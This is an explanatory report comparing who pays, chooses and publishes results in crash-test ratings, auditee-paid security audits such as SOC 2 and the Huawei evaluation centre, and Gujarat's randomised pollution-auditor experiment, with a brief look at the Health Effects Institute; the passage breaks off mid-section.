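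Insurers also have a narrower interest in safety than society does, because they pay claims, which can be much smaller than the harm. Many American states require drivers to carry as little as $25,000 of cover for each person they injure, while the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. An insurer that thought only about its claims would spend too little on preventing deaths and might care more about bumpers that are cheap to fix. Competition also forces insurers to pass on some of their savings as lower premiums.

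The arrangement also depends on having plenty of claims. American insurers handle millions of crashes a year, so they can see which ones hurt people and whether a design change helped. Insurers of a new technology, including those now covering AI companies, have far less claims data. And if a harm is so diffuse or delayed that nobody can claim for it, insurers have no financial reason to investigate it.

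### How carmakers came round to the ratings

Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997, for seven small cars. None earned more than three stars for protecting the people inside, and the Rover 100, which dated from 1980, earned one. Carmakers attacked the programme, saying its standards were too severe for any car ever to earn four stars. Volvo's S40 earned four that July. Sales of the Rover 100 collapsed, and Rover stopped making it in December. The car was near the end of its life anyway, but the collapse showed other carmakers that a poor rating could hurt sales.

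Carmakers now nominate their own models for Euro NCAP tests and want the ratings in time for launch. No law requires a rating, but What Car? reports that about 90% of models get one.

American carmakers also advertise their stars, and NHTSA says its ratings have spread new technology. It began recommending cars with forward collision warning in 2011, when about 6% of vehicles had a system good enough to qualify. By 2023 the share was 92%, according to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025). For one type of automatic braking, the share rose from under 5% in 2017 to more than 80% of 2023 models. The ratings don't explain all of this growth, because 20 carmakers had promised NHTSA and the IIHS in 2016 that they would make automatic braking standard on nearly all their cars by 2022, and the technology was getting cheaper.

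### The small overlap test and the passenger's side

By the late 2000s most cars did well in the institute's original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, but people were still dying in those cars. Institute researchers studied serious frontal crashes involving cars with good ratings and found that in nearly a quarter of the crashes, only the outer corner of the front had hit something, such as a tree, a pole or another car. The main energy-absorbing beams sit further in, so a corner impact can miss them and drive the front wheel back towards the driver's legs.

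In August 2012 the institute published the first results of a test that copied this crash. In the test, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour strikes a rigid barrier with the outer 25% of its front, on the driver's side. The first 11 cars tested were all luxury or near-luxury models, and only three earned one of the top two ratings.

Within four years, 13 carmakers had responded by changing the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned the top rating.

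But the test covered only the driver's side. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014. In 2016 the institute ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned the top rating on the passenger's side too. The Toyota RAV4 would have received the lowest, because the barrier pushed its structure 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver's-side test.

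The institute had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. Every car has a driver, and many trips have no front passenger. But some makers had little reason to fix the passenger side until someone tested it. The institute introduced a passenger-side rating in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it rated earned the top score.

Tests can also shift danger to people they leave out. A heavy vehicle has more energy to absorb when it hits a solid wall, so it needs a stiff front to score well. Experts told GAO that makers had stiffened their large vehicles for this reason, which made them more dangerous to people in small cars. In frontal collisions between cars and light trucks or vans, almost four times as many people died in the cars, according to a 2003 NHTSA study cited by GAO. The choice of dummy also matters. NHTSA's ratings in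 2005 used only dummies the size of an average man, and a seat belt and airbag tuned for him may protect a smaller woman less well.

### Do people in better-rated cars die less often?

Counting deaths per registered car would be misleading, because careful drivers may choose well-rated cars. Two models might protect their drivers equally well, with one driver death per 200 crashes in each. If the first model's owners crash half as often, it will have half as many deaths per registered car and look twice as safe.

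Researchers at the institute therefore compare deaths per crash. In 2011 Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund published a study of about ten years of American crashes in which something struck the driver's side. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex and for the vehicle's type and weight. They included only vehicles with standard side airbags, so the presence of an airbag could not explain the results. Drivers of vehicles with the top rating in the institute's side test were 70% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 64% for the second rating and 49% for the third.

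The steady progression is encouraging, but counting deaths per crash removes only part of the selection problem. Careful owners may also crash at lower speeds and wear seat belts more often, and cars with poor ratings tend to be older designs that lack other improvements.

Swedish researchers Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall avoided some of this by comparing the people in two cars that had hit each other. They reported in 2010 that cars with five Euro NCAP stars had a 68% lower risk of fatal injury than cars with two, plus or minus 32 percentage points. Since both cars were in the same collision, one owner's habit of driving slowly cannot explain much of the difference, though seat belt use and the occupants' age still could.

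A later institute study found a much smaller benefit from the small overlap ratings. Drivers in cars with the top rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than those in cars with the lowest. This is about what one would expect from a test that covers only some frontal crashes. For example, if a quarter of frontal crash deaths happen in small overlap crashes and a better design prevents half of those, frontal crash deaths fall by an eighth.

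The evidence for the early US ratings is weaker. Charles Kahane of NHTSA found in 1994 that in head-on collisions the driver of the car with the better score had a 20% to 25% lower risk of death. But congressional auditors warned in GAO's *Highway Safety* that the ranking of two cars might change if NHTSA tested them again, and that differences in test scores might not appear in real crashes. Part of the problem is that each test destroys a car, so a programme can rarely afford to repeat one.

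The number of lives the ratings have saved is even harder to measure than how well they identify safer cars. *The US Invented Life Saving Car Safety Ratings Now They're Useless* quotes Euro NCAP's claim that it helped save more than 78,000 lives in 20 years. Tougher European crash standards took effect during the same period, and some of the safety improvements would have happened without the ratings.

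### How the US programme fell behind

More than 95% of the vehicles that NHTSA crashed in 2004 received four or five stars, so the ratings did little to help buyers compare vehicles or give manufacturers an incentive to improve. The institute's side test was much harder. It used a barrier shaped like the front of a pickup truck or SUV and dummies the size of a small woman. NHTSA used a lower barrier, and its side-crash ratings did not include head injuries. GAO found that 21 of the 27 vehicles with the institute's lowest rating in this test had four or five stars from the government.

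The institute could change a test at any time. NHTSA generally invited public comments first, and its policy was to update the legal standard before the rating, so the ratings lagged behind the law they were meant to exceed. In September 2007 the legal frontal test began moving to 35 miles per hour, the same speed as the ratings test.

NHTSA made its ratings tougher for 2011 models and acknowledged in its 2025 notice that this was still the last major upgrade. An overhaul it proposed in 2015 never took effect. The institute had introduced the small overlap test by 2015, and it added a more violent side test in 2021 and started checking back-seat protection in 2022.

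Late in 2024 NHTSA decided to add pedestrian protection and four driver-assistance features to its programme, starting with 2026 models. In April 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers and their suppliers, asked for a delay of at least a year. Its best argument was that NHTSA had not yet published the procedure for the pedestrian tests, which carmakers needed in order to redesign their bonnets. NHTSA agreed and postponed the changes to 2027 models.

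The carmakers asked for the delay, but NHTSA's slowness gave them good grounds. The agency has also shrunk, from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Congress gave it $23 million less for fiscal 2026 than the already reduced budget the administration had requested.

Politics has disrupted the programme before. NHTSA published its first results in *The Car Book* shortly before the 1980 election, and most of the cars failed. The next administration's head of NHTSA dropped the book, even after its author proposed charging readers $2 a copy to cover the cost. According to CBT News, Michiel van Ratingen, who runs Euro NCAP, blames political divisions for the slow progress of NHTSA's programme today.

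NHTSA finally released its first pedestrian safety test results on 18 September 2026, with 102 models from 10 manufacturers passing (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*). In August it had proposed delaying other updates again, by one year for a crash-avoidance technology rating and by two years for new overall ratings and a revised window label, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026).

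The new legal minimum may also take effect later than planned. In November, NHTSA proposed giving carmakers until September 2031, instead of 2029, to meet a new standard for automatic emergency braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). A safety group called the delay unnecessary, while NHTSA said the technology had progressed less than the agency expected.

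### Money, testers, publication and pay

Insurers fund the IIHS, which runs crash tests at its own centre, and American taxpayers fund NHTSA, which hires outside laboratories. Neither source of funding favours a particular carmaker. Under Euro NCAP's sponsorship system, however, a carmaker can pay for the assessment of its own car and normally chooses the laboratory. This is close to a company paying its own auditor, but the carmaker cannot choose the test, and Euro NCAP can overrule its choice of laboratory. No make of car may go to the same laboratory more than three times in a row.

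A carmaker cannot avoid a Euro NCAP rating just by delaying. If a model that its maker nominated is still unrated six months after the first cars reach the road, a Euro NCAP member can take over and pay for the tests. The maker can replace a bad result if it pays for a retest. It has to ask soon after the car goes on sale, find the cause, correct the production line, and recall or otherwise fix the cars already sold. Euro NCAP then publishes only the new result. Buyers don't learn about the original failure, but their cars get the repair, which is probably worth more to them.

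NHTSA publishes the results of its own crash tests, good or bad. For driver-assistance features and pedestrian protection, it relies on carmakers to declare that their cars pass, much as they do for the legal minimum. A carmaker can choose not to report, but the car's ratings page will then show the pedestrian result as "not submitted". That should help buyers who would never have thought to ask about pedestrian protection.

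None of the three programmes pays its testers more for a good result. But Euro NCAP's laboratories have a reason to please carmakers that may choose them again, and a carmaker that tests its own driver-assistance system gains directly from reporting a pass.

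## Security audits paid for by the audited company

A security audit checks whether a company protects its systems and data as a written standard requires. In most audits, the company hires and pays its own auditor. An outsider usually needs the company's permission to check its security, because its servers and staff records aren't for sale, unlike the cars that crash testers can buy from a dealer.

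Companies buy audits because someone else demands them. A business that hands its payroll to an outside firm wants to know that the firm will protect the data. Card networks require shops that take cards to meet a security standard, and governments require audits of some of the technology they buy. A company without the right report can lose the sale, as a drug maker can without FDA approval. But the FDA's own staff examine a drug maker's evidence, while most software customers rely on the auditor.

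### How a company gets a SOC 2 report

The usual security audit report in American software is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria.

1. A customer asks for a report, and the company hires an accounting firm. Many companies first buy software that gathers the evidence, and the software vendor may recommend an auditor.
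2. The company decides which of its systems the report will cover and, according to KSM, an accounting firm, which criteria. There are five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, and each extra category adds to the cost, as Crowe's *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report* explains.
3. The company describes the system and its controls, such as closing the accounts of people who leave. It also states in writing that the controls meet the criteria.
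4. The auditor tests the controls. A type 1 report covers their design on one date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.
5. A licensed accountant signs an opinion. The fee is typically tens of thousands of dollars, and the profession's rules forbid making it depend on the result.
6. The company shares the report with customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) notes that only readers who know enough about the system and its risks are supposed to use it.

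In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki says that SOC 2 gives as much assurance as a financial audit. She also says that it is not a certification, because two companies with reports may have had different things examined. A report can cover one product and omit another, or leave out the controls of a supplier that runs the company's servers. The auditor checks that the controls work as described but does not have to try to break into the company's systems.

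Auditors also test samples. Suppose 500 people left a company last year and it forgot to close the accounts of 25 of them. An auditor who checks 25 of the 500 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding no mistakes, and an attacker needs only one open account.

### Cheap reports and the allegations against Delve

Dozens of vendors now sell software for preparing SOC 2 reports. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reports that some vendors promise results in weeks or even hours, send clients to networks of accounting firms, and allude in their marketing to thousands of reports a year. One experienced auditor described sets of reports that were identical apart from the client's logo.

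An auditor who depends on such a vendor has to please both the vendor and the company being audited. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns about contracts in which the vendor sets the audit fee or deadline, and about auditors who get many of their clients from one vendor. It says promising a "clean audit" may break the profession's rules.

In 2026 an anonymous writer, who claimed to work for a former client, accused Delve, a compliance start-up valued at $300 million, of fraud. According to Inc., the writer alleged that Delve produced identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls and used unaccredited overseas firms. Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign"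 based on invented claims and selected screenshots. Several clients announced that they were moving to rivals, and the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory.

These events do not prove the allegations. In early December 2026, a notice on AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page still said that the institute was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. The notice does not name the vendor or report any findings.

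The AICPA's main check on auditors is peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) says that enrolled firms must have a review every three years. The firm under review generally hires and pays its reviewer, so this check is also paid for by the party being examined. A reviewer who looks at only one SOC 2 file would also miss copied reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes May 2026 guidance that advises reviewers to compare several files, often about five, where the risk looks high. Under that guidance, reviewers should treat audits with identical risk assessments, samples and tests as failing professional standards. The AICPA also planned to contact the reviewers of firms that do SOC 2 work, starting in June.

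### Payment cards: an approved list of testers

Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks set up the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to manage a shared security standard for card data. A large merchant usually hires an assessor from the council's approved list every year. Smaller merchants mostly assess themselves, and many that sell online also pay an approved company to scan their websites every three months. The results go to the bank that handles the merchant's card payments. The council trains and tests the assessors and scanning companies, and can remove them from its approved lists. It first removed an assessor in 2011.

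*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) tested the scans on an online shop built with deliberate flaws. The researchers bought scans from six services, which charged between $250 and $2,995 a year. Most of the services certified the shop while it had serious faults in its encryption and server settings. The researchers also checked 1,203 real shopping sites themselves, and 86% had at least one fault that should have made the site fail a scan. They did not know which of these sites had paid for a scan, so the test shop is better evidence about the services.

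Companies have also suffered large thefts soon after passing an assessment. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, about two months before attackers began stealing 40 million card numbers. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for other businesses, passed in 2008, the same year attackers were stealing data on about 130 million cards.

In 2009 Visa defended the standard by saying that investigators had never found a breached company to be fully compliant at the time of the breach. This may well be true, but the standard has hundreds of detailed requirements, and an investigator who knows that thieves got in will probably find one that the company missed. If the company had missed it for months, the assessor should have noticed. Two banks sued the security company that they believed had assessed Target, but soon dropped the case.

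Researchers cannot tell from a few breaches whether assessments reduce theft overall. They would need to compare similar companies with and without assessments, which is difficult when the card networks require almost everyone to comply.

### Common Criteria: a government signs the certificate

Common Criteria is an international standard for the security of products such as operating systems and the chips in identity cards. The vendor hires a licensed laboratory to evaluate the product, but a national body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. More than 30 countries recognise these certificates, at least for the less demanding evaluations.

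In the United States, the National Security Agency used to evaluate products itself without charging the vendor. The work was thorough but so slow that products could be out of date before they passed. Laboratories paid by the vendor replaced this system and were faster, but the security engineer Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that the change had damaged incentives, because a vendor could now choose the laboratory with a reputation for being the easiest.

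Vendors could also influence what an audit tested. In 2002, Windows 2000 earned a fairly high Common Criteria grade against requirements that assumed its users were not hostile. The certificate was accurate but had little to do with the attacks that most buyers were worried about. The American scheme later stopped accepting vendors' own security claims and evaluated products only against requirements it had approved, though vendors still pay the laboratories.

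A national body can miss security flaws too. In 2017 researchers found that widely used Infineon chips, including models with Common Criteria certificates, generated encryption keys that attackers could crack. Estonia had to update or replace the keys on about 750,000 identity cards.

### American government cloud services

The US government has used a programme called FedRAMP since 2011 to decide which cloud services are safe for its agencies. ProPublica reported that FedRAMP relies partly on assessors that the cloud company hires and pays. ProPublica also found that FedRAMP authorised Microsoft's GCC High, a service for sensitive government data, despite a troubling verdict from the programme's own reviewers in late 2024.

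Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors paid by Microsoft, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get all the security information they needed, according to Gadget Review's summary of the investigation. Kratos faced corrective action and maintained that the product, GCC High, met the requirements. Microsoft called the reporting flawed and said GCC High had passed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, accredited assessors and FedRAMP.

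The assessors deserve credit for the private warnings, which also suggest that a tester may tell an overseer things it would hesitate to put in a report for a paying client. But the overseer then has to be willing to refuse approval, which is difficult once agencies depend on the product.

### The Huawei centre in Britain

Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied much of the equipment in Britain's phone and broadband networks. Under an agreement with the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury in 2010 to look for flaws in its own products. Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and agreed its annual budget. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and the government set up an oversight board the following year.

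The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes the safeguards:

- The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry.
- The NCSC had the final say over which products the centre examined.
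- The centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.
- Huawei had to supply software and hardware within agreed times.
- The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. GCHQ had run the selection process.
- The board reported to the government's National Security Adviser every year, and the government published the report.

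These checks found small problems. In 2020 Huawei delivered six of nine hardware requests late. The letter that gave the centre's director authority over money and hiring expired in December without an immediate replacement. The board concluded that neither problem had compromised the centre's work. It was more concerned about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's choice of products.

The board's verdicts became much harsher over time. In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". A year later the board could offer only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the source code it inspected matched the software running in British networks. The 2019 report found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's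 software engineering but did not attribute them to Chinese state interference, according to Skadden (2019). Converge Digest reported that the 2020 report disclosed a flaw of "national significance", and that the board had seen nothing to give it confidence in Huawei's plan to fix the underlying defects.

Huawei fixed specific faults. One old operating system, which its supplier was about to stop supporting, ran on a very large number of circuit boards. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the network operators had dealt with 52% of these boards, another 23% had reached the end of their supported life, and 25% still needed work. Huawei also repaired every vulnerability that the centre reported that year. But the centre could not make Huawei write better software, and the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

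In January 2020 the government decided that Huawei could keep a limited role in Britain's networks, despite the critical reports. It reversed the decision in July, banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordering operators to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new American sanctions, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips and made the NCSC doubt that it could still vouch for some products.

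Huawei accepted public criticism because Britain had made the centre a condition of the company's presence in British networks. If Huawei had cut the budget or blocked a report, it would have risked losing the market. The government's control over the choice of products and the published verdict mattered more than who paid the salaries. Huawei was already paying for the centre before 2014, but the centre had no board and the public learned very little.

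The centre's reports could not show whether Huawei's software was unusually bad, because Britain did not examine Huawei's main rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, in the same way. The model would also be hard to copy widely. In 2020, the centre's 39 staff produced 30 reports about one company, though lockdowns may have reduced their output that year.

### Is auditee-pays good enough?

When the audited company pays, audits need no public money, and their supply can grow as fast as demand. A small software firm can get a report when it needs one without waiting for a government to fund a laboratory. The cost also falls on the company whose systems create the risk, which passes it on through its prices to the customers who asked for the report. Competition between auditors should make audits cheaper, which is useful if customers can tell a good audit from a bad one.

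Customers often can't tell a careful security audit from a copied one. Suppose a careful SOC 2 audit costs $40,000 and a copied one costs $4,000. The careful audit would reduce the expected losses from a breach by $100,000, of which $20,000 would fall on the company and $80,000 on its 100 customers. That is worth the extra $36,000 to the company and its customers combined, but the company alone would be $16,000 worse off. If the customers accept either report, the company has a reason to buy the copied one.

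The customers could insist on better audits, but each stands to save only $800. None would therefore spend $1,000 of staff time checking the report properly, even though one good check would serve all 100 customers. Checking an audit is itself a kind of public good, and keeping reports confidential makes the results harder to share.

Pawlicki answers that companies need honest audits for their own protection, because a breach could ruin them, and she says that most do hire credible auditors. Her argument is true of companies with a lot to lose, but less true of a start-up that needs a report within days to win its first large customer. That start-up has a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor, and other auditors then face pressure to match the lenient auditor's price.

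Overseers can improve these audits without paying for them. They can write the test, read the auditor's work, compare reports from different clients and send testers a system with known flaws. A bigger change is to alter who chooses and pays the auditor, which researchers have tested in a randomised trial with pollution auditors in India.

### The four questions

| | Who supplies the money | Who chooses the tester and the question | Who controls publication | Does the tester's pay depend on the result? |
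|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The audited company | The company chooses the auditor, systems and categories; the AICPA writes the criteria | The company, within limits on who may use the report | Not the fee, but a strict auditor may lose the client |
| Payment cards | The merchant | The merchant chooses from an approved list; the council writes the standard | The merchant and its bank; full reports stay private | As for SOC 2 |
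| Common Criteria | The vendor | The vendor chooses a licensed laboratory; the vendor or a national scheme sets the requirements | The national body publishes certificates; failed attempts usually stay private | As for SOC 2 |
| Huawei centre | Huawei | Huawei owned the centre; the NCSC had the final say over products | The oversight board and the government | No, but the centre needed Huawei to stay in Britain |

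The Huawei centre's staff did not have to win the next contract, but they had their own reason to be careful, because a finding bad enough to drive Huawei out of Britain would also have ended most of their work.

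## Pollution evidence: auditors assigned by lot and a jointly funded institute

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, much as software companies choose their security auditors. In 2009 four economists and the state's regulator began testing a system that assigned auditors by lottery and paid them from a central fund. In the United States, the Health Effects Institute (HEI), founded in 1980, takes money from both the environmental regulator and the vehicle industry, and commissions pollution studies that neither controls.

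### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop industrial waste being dumped in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment that assigned auditors by lot. The High Court responded by making heavily polluting plants submit a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, samples its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the board.

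Plants hired and paid their own auditors, and the board rarely checked the results. Audit teams did need technical qualifications, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could also strike off an auditor for false reports. Board officials suspected some auditors but had no proof, according to a teaching case by the HKS Case Program (2016) at Harvard. Plant owners thought the audits were useless and sued in 2005 to end them, complaining that the board never did anything with the reports, but they lost.

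The low price of audits should have been a warning that they were not being done properly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Competition can lower prices, but an auditor still has to visit the plant three times and pay a laboratory to analyse the samples, so one who charged 24,000 rupees was probably skipping some of the measurements. Plants had no reason to object, because they were buying a document for the regulator and already knew roughly how much they polluted.

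### How the experiment worked

The economists studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About nine in ten made textiles. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. A random draw gave each plant an auditor, which the plant could not replace.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised. This was enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.
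3. Staff from engineering colleges made back-checks, which are second, unannounced measurements used to test whether an auditor reported truthfully. Each reading had a 20% chance of a back-check. The checkers measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

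A 20% chance of a back-check on each visit is a bigger deterrent than it sounds, because the risk of being checked grows with each set of results an auditor invents. An auditor who invents the results of ten visits has an 89% chance of having at least one checked, if the checks are independent. One mismatch would prove little, because pollution varies from day to day, so the researchers averaged the differences across pollutants before ranking the auditors.

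Near the end of the second year, they also sent the checkers to a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there did not know this might happen.

### What the back-checks found

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in chimney smoke. The back-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously clustered just below the limit, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. If the cluster had come from plants doing just enough to comply, the back-checks would have found it too.

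Across all the pollutants, 29% of the readings in ordinary audits falsely showed compliance. Auditors may have reported some of these readings honestly, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the back-checks were a surprise. But plants under the new system also knew the date, and false reports of compliance were about 80% less common there, at roughly 5% of readings.

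In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and those firms reported more violations at the plants assigned to them by lottery. The difference therefore did not arise simply because the new system attracted more honest auditors. This is unusually direct evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports.

### Did the plants pollute less?

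About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system than at those under the old one.

A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average. Using it as a common unit let the researchers combine pollutants that are measured in different units. One of these was biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen that microbes use as they break down waste in water. Among plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, the average back-check reading was 191 milligrams per litre, the standard deviation was 203 and the legal limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit but would still leave the average plant at about five times that limit.

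The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants probably cut their pollution because accurate reports put them at risk of penalties that the board rarely imposed on plants closer to the limit. When its inspectors found a plant polluting at less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

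This result is less certain than the finding about false reports. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for much of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were real because those plants had long records of violations. Almost all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

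The researchers also tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. According to preliminary results in their report to 3ie, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), doubling inspections from two to four a year led to more citations for violations but no clear fall in pollution. They attributed this to the several steps that still separate an inspection from a penalty.

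They estimated the extra cost of the new audits, including what plants spent on cleaning up, at about $1,300 per plant, and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They warned that these numbers were far from definitive, partly because the only cleanup spending they had counted was on equipment.

### What the experiment could not show

The researchers tested the new system as a package because they had too few plants to test its parts separately, so they could not measure how much each part contributed. The parts probably depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would get business. Assigning auditors by lot would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus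 began, which suggests the bonus mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time.

The study also covered only two years and one state, and mostly one industry. Over a longer period, auditors might learn to bribe the checkers. Under both systems, roughly 30% of plants filed no audit each year, and the dirtiest plants had the most to gain from not filing.

Chimney smoke is also unusually easy to check. A second team can resample it with the same instruments and should get a similar answer on average. But two competent auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a company's security is adequate. Anyone copying the scheme, including the proposed clearinghouse that would assign auditors to AI developers, would need to decide which findings a second team could reproduce.

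### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the audits existed by court order, so the High Court had to agree to any change, which it did in 2015. Software has assigned auditors at random since March of that year, so neither the plants nor the board's staff can choose them, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. Plants pay a fixed fee for the audit. Research money covered the audits in the experiment, but making plants pay does little harm when they can choose neither the auditor nor the price.

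The lottery lasted at least five years. In April 2020 the board postponed the start of that year's audits because of the pandemic and said it would still assign auditors at random (order reproduced in Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications*, 2020).

The 2015 reform promised back-checks of auditors' work, 3ie reported at the time, but four years later board officials were still reading the reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suspected the reason was a shortage of staff or money, or resistance from auditors.

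This omission is serious because the back-checks had been both the main deterrent and the only direct measure of whether auditors told the truth. The 80% fall in false reports is therefore a result of the experiment and cannot be assumed for the system Gujarat later ran.

The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh also considered versions of the scheme but did not change their rules. On 29 August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors, which require random assignment and bar auditors from having financial ties to the companies they audit. But an auditor's functions under the rules also include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company itself, and the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. A new agency will monitor the auditors, but its listed duties do not include repeat measurements.

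Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest in how auditors are paid. It also reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chair of one of these boards, told the outlet that even good audits would need authorities able to act on them.

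### The Health Effects Institute

An audit can establish how much a factory or car emits, but deciding how much is too much requires health research. This research affects regulations that cost carmakers a great deal, so carmakers have reason to distrust studies by the regulator, and the public has reason to distrust studies by carmakers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to produce findings that both would accept.

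HEI says that it typically receives balanced funding from the EPA and vehicle makers around the world. Its sponsors include Ford, Toyota, Volkswagen and the engine maker Cummins. Several groups stand between their money and the results, according to a federal grant record republished by HigherGov:

- HEI consults the EPA, the companies and others on a five-year research plan.
- A research committee of outside scientists invites proposals, has other experts assess them and picks the winners. HEI's board gives final approval.
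- A separate review committee examines each finished study and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
- HEI publishes the study and the commentary together.

A second committee is a sensible precaution, because people who chose a study may be reluctant to admit that it went badly. HEI has also published findings that its industrial sponsors might not have welcomed. A 2010 review found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse. A 2025 study found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, while local measures against congestion had done little.

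### Checking the Harvard Six Cities study

HEI's best-known work was a check on other people's research. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported on about 8,000 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data on about half a million people, also linked fine particles to early death.

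The EPA relied on both studies when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the results and wanted to see the data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so HEI gave an independent team access to the records without making them public.

The team checked the data against the original records, repeated the calculations, tried other statistical methods and published its reanalysis in 2000. For the Six Cities study, it found an increase of 28%, close to the original 26%. It also found complications, including a stronger link among people with less education and a link between deaths and sulphur dioxide. HEI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes the project as a model for the institute's later work.

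Republicans in Congress kept objecting to what they called "secret science", and in 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the data. They had a point, because outsiders still had to trust a team they had not chosen. But publishing the records could have exposed participants' medical histories, and a reanalysis paid for by only one side would have convinced fewer people.

Another weakness of HEI's design is that both sponsors help shape the research plan. This protects each sponsor from the other, but it protects the public less when neither wants a question studied. For example, a regulator may not welcome evidence that its past limits were too weak, and carmakers would have no reason to insist on it.

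### When the two halves stopped matching

HEI's funding has recently become less balanced:

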